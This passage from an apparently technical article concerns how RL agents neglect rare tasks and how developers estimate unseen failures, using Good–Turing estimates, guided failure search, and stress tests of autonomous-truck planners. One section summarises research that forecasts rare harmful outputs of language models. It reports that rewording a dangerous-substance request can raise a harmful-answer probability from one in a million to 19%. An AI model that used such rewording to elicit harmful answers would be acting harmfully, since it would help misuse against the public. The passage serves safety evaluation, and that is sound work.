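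|---|---|---|
| Always cross the bridge | 0.30 | 1.68 |
| Always take the detour | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| See the rain first, and cross if it will cost less than 0.4 | 0.22 | 0.40 |

An agent that can't see the rain before choosing must give up either average return or safety, however much it trains. With a rain gauge, it gets the highest average return of the three policies and does as well as the detour in the worst cases.

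A small network or a short training run can also force a trade-off. When training is short, each episode on a hard task replaces one on an easy task. More training can remove the resulting loss in performance, but not a loss caused by hidden information. RACGEN's agent observes the gravity and wind, so more training may recover its lost high returns.

Without any of these limits, there should be no lasting trade-off. The average may still fall temporarily while the agent practises difficult tasks, so slow learning could look like a lasting trade-off if a comparison stops early.

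An experiment could separate these causes by training agents on the same tasks with random sampling and with tail sampling, while varying three conditions:

- whether the agent sees the task's parameters
- the size of its network
- the length of training

Khazad-Dum would be a good test of hidden information, because the agent can't detect the rain until it steps onto the bridge. If the loss in average return disappears when the agent can observe the rain beforehand, hidden information caused it. HalfCheetah-Mass would suit tests of capacity and training, since the agent can infer its mass from how it moves. If the loss shrinks with a larger network or longer training, the cause was a lack of capacity or training.

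The experiment should also vary the share of training tasks drawn from the tail, and plot the average return against the worst-5% return for each share. A method that raises the whole curve improves learning. If it only moves results along the curve, it changes the balance between common and difficult tasks, which developers could also do by changing the share.

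## Failures that training never sampled

Developers can only check whether an agent has neglected a task if they know the task exists. When the task distribution is heavy-tailed, many tasks the agent will meet in use never come up in training, and others differ in ways nobody recorded. Developers can still use training data to estimate the total probability of the missing tasks. Under stronger assumptions, they can also estimate where the agent is likely to fail.

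### What a test without failures shows

Suppose an agent attempts n tasks drawn independently from φ and fails none of them. If its true failure rate is p, this happens with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. That probability drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is the approximate 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate. The bound is 0.3% after 1,000 tasks without a failure and 0.03% after 10,000.

The bound limits how often failures occur but not how much each one reduces the return. At a failure rate of 0.03%, the average return falls by 0.03 points if each failure reduces the return by 100 points, and by 300 points if each reduces it by a million.

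Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, give the example of a car company for which one crash outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company should deploy the car only if it crashes less than once in 100 million miles. To show this with 95% confidence by random testing, the car would have to drive about 300 million miles without a crash. The number of tests needed for the standard guarantee on a sample average grows with the square of the largest possible loss, so a largest loss 1,000 times as big requires a million times as many tests.

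(The paper also states that 2/p tests have a more than 50% chance of missing every failure. Its own formula gives e^(−2), or about 14%.)

### Estimating the unseen mass

The formula for the unseen mass in Berend and Kontorovich's work requires the probability of every task, which developers rarely know. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the codebreakers I. J. Good and Alan Turing, requires only the sample:

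G = f₁/n,

where f₁ is the number of singletons, the tasks that appear exactly once in n draws.

*On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2015) explains why the number of tasks seen exactly once, divided by the number of draws n, estimates the unseen mass. A task of probability p appears exactly once in n draws with probability np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Summing over all tasks and dividing by n gives Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which is the expected unseen mass after n − 1 draws. Another way to see this is to remove one draw at random. Its task is absent from the remaining n − 1 draws only if it appeared once in the full sample.

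In a sample of 1,000 tasks with 20 singletons, the estimated unseen mass is 2%. With 200 singletons it is 20%, so about one in five tasks that the agent meets in use will be missing from the sample. The singleton count varies by chance by roughly its square root, which makes the first estimate uncertain by about 0.4 percentage points and the second by about 1.4.

An agent may handle new tasks that resemble familiar ones, so an unseen mass of 20% doesn't imply a 20% failure rate. Testing the agent on new draws can measure how often it fails on unseen tasks. Of 1,000 draws, about 200 would be tasks it has never practised. If it passes all 200, its failure rate on such tasks is at most about 1.5%, with 95% confidence.

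The estimate works best for heavy tails. Under the power law with a = 2, a sample of 10,000 contains about 69 singletons and a sample of a million contains about 690, so the relative error shrinks as the sample grows. Under the geometric distribution with r = 1/2, the expected number of singletons stays near 1.4 however large the sample is, so the estimate varies between zero and a few times 1/n.

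Mossel and Ohannessian prove that no other estimator can avoid this problem for every distribution. They construct pairs of light-tailed distributions that can produce identical samples even though their unseen masses are in a ratio of 7 to 5. Developers who know that the distribution is geometric can estimate r and calculate the unseen mass from it, but the result depends on that assumption. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) warns against treating the unseen mass as zero. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) proposes an estimator with less bias than Good–Turing, but bias is a small part of the error when there are only one or two singletons.

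Good–Turing also assumes independent draws from φ, so developers can't apply it to tasks that a curriculum selected. They must decide what counts as the same task, too. If a language-model training set contains each prompt only once, the estimated probability that the next task is new is 100% unless developers group similar prompts.

*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) shows how much this choice matters. It divides recordings from wearable motion sensors into 14 activities. Adding the sensor's tilt produces 44 categories, and adding the intensity of movement produces 78. With a still finer division, about 95% of the probability lies in categories with fewer than five examples.

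Pal and colleagues present this measure as a Good–Turing method, but they calculate it from observed shares, which assign zero probability to unseen categories. The Good–Turing version for "fewer than five examples" is the share of draws in categories that appear five times or fewer. Their calculation leaves out categories that appear exactly five times, so their figure is the same or lower.

### Learning from weaker agents

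The unseen mass shows how often an agent will meet new tasks, but not which of them it will fail. Uesato and colleagues train a network to predict the failures. Their simulated humanoid fell only about once in 110,000 episodes, so the finished agent's results would have contained too few failures to train the network.

They therefore use results from earlier in training, when the agent failed more often. The network predicts the probability of failure from the starting conditions, the stage of training and the amount of random exploration. Suppose this probability is g(x)h(θ), where g depends on the starting condition x and h on the version of the agent θ. If an early version fails 1,000 times as often as the final one, the network can learn g from about a thousandth as many episodes. Its estimate of h for the final agent may be wrong, but that error multiplies every prediction by the same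 factor, so the ranking of starting conditions stays the same.

To search for a failure, the algorithm draws 1,000 starting conditions for a driving agent or 10,000 for the humanoid. It runs the agent only on the condition with the highest predicted risk, then repeats until the agent fails. The table shows median results for five agents in each environment.

| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
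| Episodes to find a failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to find a failure, guided search | 5 | 33 |
| Median saving | 198 times | 3,100 times |
| Time to find a failure, random testing | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Time to find a failure, guided search with predictor training | 6 minutes | 76 minutes |

The predictor also helps estimate the failure rate. The algorithm samples starting conditions in proportion to φ(x)√f(x), where f(x) is the predicted risk, and corrects the estimate with importance weights. The square root is the best choice because the outcome is partly random. A condition that causes failure 1% of the time should be sampled, relative to φ, a tenth as often as one that always causes failure.

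Estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% confidence, took 750 driving episodes instead of 11,000, and 15,000 humanoid episodes instead of 510,000. These 14-fold and 34-fold reductions are smaller than those for finding a first failure, because an estimate has to account for every way of failing.

A simpler search reran the starting conditions that had caused failures in training. For the humanoid, this usually beat random testing, but it found no failures for one of the five agents, which had learned to handle those conditions but still failed on others. Retesting past failures can therefore make an agent look more reliable than it is, unless a model generalises from those failures to new conditions.

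The guided search found failures on tasks the agent had never practised. The humanoid could start in any of 60 million poses, so almost every test pose was new to it. But the search relies on earlier agents failing in ways related to the final agent's failures. It could miss failures caused by damage to the four-legged robot in Paul and colleagues' experiment, because early agents that ran too slowly for damage to matter would never fail that way.

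The last version of an agent also may not be the safest. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid from different stages of training and found that reliability did not rise steadily. Random testing recorded no failures for 36 of them, so it couldn't rank them. The predictor helped select a version that was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

### Failure searches in automated driving

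Later work applies similar searches to commercial software. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested an autonomous truck's planner in a simulator. Another vehicle cut in front of the truck while the researchers added errors to its perceived position.

They compared random errors with two search methods. Adaptive stress testing (AST) uses reinforcement learning to train an adversary to choose errors that lead to a collision, and rewards it for choosing probable ones. Diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS) trains a generative model on the most dangerous error sequences found so far, then uses it to produce new ones.

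| Method | Test episodes | Share with a collision | Average log-probability of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 2,000 | 0% | – |
| AST | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 |
| DiFS | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 |

The collision shares measure how well the searches work, not how often the truck would crash. The random test gives an upper bound of 0.15% on the crash rate under the assumed errors. AST found collisions easily, but most of them required much less probable errors than the collisions DiFS found. Avoiding four of the nine DiFS collisions would have required harder braking than the truck can manage. Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner.

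All these results depend on the model of perception errors. Warner and colleagues use a normal distribution whose spread grows with distance, and they treat it as the limit on an acceptable sensor's errors. Real sensor errors can be skewed, and heavy-tailed errors could cause failures that almost never occur under this model.

A search can also miss rare failures, just as an agent neglects rare tasks. AST tended to find the same pattern of failure repeatedly. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) first trained one model on vehicles approaching a crossroads from four directions. Collisions with vehicles from the north were much more frequent and soon dominated the training data, so the model missed the other failures. Training a separate model for each direction avoided this but required knowing the directions in advance. *Diffusion Models for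 Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) likewise treats the variety of failures and their rarity as separate difficulties.

When developers train on the failures they find, the variety of those failures matters. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a simple classification problem with one general rule and ten regions of exceptions. A network trained on only one exception region reached 45.4% accuracy on the other nine, while a network trained on all ten reached 77.2% on those nine. However, the second network's training set covered the ordinary cases less thoroughly, and its accuracy on them was 70.8% instead of 92.4%.

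### Forecasting rare failures of language models

For language models, the usual question is whether a failure absent from a few hundred test prompts will appear among millions of real ones. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that a model's answers to the same prompt vary, so a prompt that once produced a safe answer may still have a small probability p of producing a harmful one. Researchers can measure p for each prompt.

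They then use extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, to extrapolate. Let Q(n) be the value of p that only one prompt in n exceeds. Their method assumes that, for large n,

−ln(−ln Q(n)) = A + B ln n.

It fits A and B to the ten prompts with the highest p. Under this formula, −ln Q(n) shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose one prompt in 100 has a p above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a p above 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks in size from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds. Two more tenfold increases in n shrink it to 2.67 and then 1.78, so the formula predicts a probability of about 1.7% for the worst of 100,000 prompts.

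Jones and colleagues tested the method on prompts that ask for instructions to make dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores, were too low 72% of the time.

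The average error was still 1.7 powers of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, those that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. The method is therefore more useful for warning of a possible failure than for ruling one out.

Its forecasts assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, and that the ten highest scores already follow the pattern of the extreme tail. People trying to misuse a model can violate the first assumption by changing their prompts. Mossel and Ohannessian extended their impossibility proof to continuous distributions, showing that no method can reliably estimate the probability of exceeding the sample's maximum without some assumption about the tail, like the second one.

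Measuring p requires many answers when p is very small. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduce the number needed by a factor of 10 to 20. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, then use importance weights to recover the original probability. The method requires access to the model's weights and a second model to judge the answers, and this second model can make mistakes.

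Their measurements also show that checking one answer per prompt can miss most of the requests that are able to draw a harmful answer. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when the researchers took only its most likely answer. With 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Rewording a request could also change p, the probability of a harmful answer, by several powers of ten. For one request to Phi-4, rewording raised p from about one in a million to 19%.

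Angell and colleagues also forecast the worst p among unseen prompts, with good results. But they randomly split 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests into a test set and a "deployment" set, so almost every request had versions in both. The result shows that the method can forecast the effect of new wordings, but not how it would perform on a new kind of request.

### Groups without labels

Sometimes the agent has practised the neglected tasks, but the records don't distinguish them from other tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds on 95% of tasks labelled "night driving", and roads are wet in 5% of those tasks. It could be succeeding on 98.9% of the dry-road tasks but only 20% of the wet-road ones. The wet-road failures would not show up in the label's average or in a singleton count by label.

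Medical imaging researchers call this hidden stratification. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) looks for hidden groups by clustering the features that a classifier computes for images with the same label, then comparing error rates between clusters. In a set of chest X-rays, this produced clusters in which a high proportion of images showed chest drains, the tubes that treat a collapsed lung. In the MURA dataset, the clusters had no useful interpretation.

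*No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) adds a second step, training the classifier to reduce its loss on the worst cluster. Both approaches can find only differences that the classifier's features represent. If a driving agent's network doesn't represent the shine of a wet road, clustering its features may not separate wet nights from dry ones. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) compares discovered groups with recorded attributes such as age and sex, and averages over several runs because the groups can change with the random seed.

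In reinforcement learning, an agent can infer which group a task belongs to from what happens during an episode. In *Group Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Latent Variables*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2022) give the agent a probability for each group and train it for the worst case among probabilities close to its current estimates. In their experiments, this was more robust to errors in those estimates than standard robust training. The method protects an agent that confuses one modelled group with another, but not one that encounters a group the model leaves out.

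Developers who can replay tasks exactly have a simpler way to detect a hidden group. In the night-driving example, they could save 1,000 situations and run the agent ten times on each. If every situation had a 95% success rate, fewer than one in 10,000 would produce five or more failures. With the hidden group, about 50 of the 1,000 would. This test needs no labels or clusters, and developers can then examine those 50 situations for a common cause.

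### What to log during training

A training team could record four quantities to notice neglect early.

| Quantity | How to record it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Return by task frequency | Group tasks by how often φ produces them, and average the return in each group | Poor results on rare tasks that the overall average hides |
| Worst-α return under uniform sampling | Give every task the same number of attempts, select the worst fraction α, and score those tasks on new attempts, as Rutherford and colleagues did | Risky tasks, whether common or rare |
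| Singleton count | Count the tasks or kinds of task that appear exactly once in independent draws from φ | How often the agent will meet something new |
| Tasks with no success so far | List them with the number of attempts at each | Tasks that are neglected, impossible or wrongly graded |

When tasks vary continuously, for example by door position, the meaning of "uniform" depends on the chosen parameters and their range, so the team should keep both fixed throughout training. If a curriculum chooses the training tasks, the team also needs to draw separate tasks from φ for the singleton count, but it doesn't need to run the agent on them.

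The singleton count is also a check on φ. If the count implies that 2% of tasks in deployment will be new, but 100 of the first 1,000 are new, the training distribution doesn't match the deployment distribution. None of the four quantities can detect this mismatch from training data alone, because that data contains only tasks the simulator can produce.

A list of tasks the agent has never solved is hard to interpret without the number of attempts at each. If the agent has failed all eight attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence. If it has failed all 300, the upper bound is 1%.
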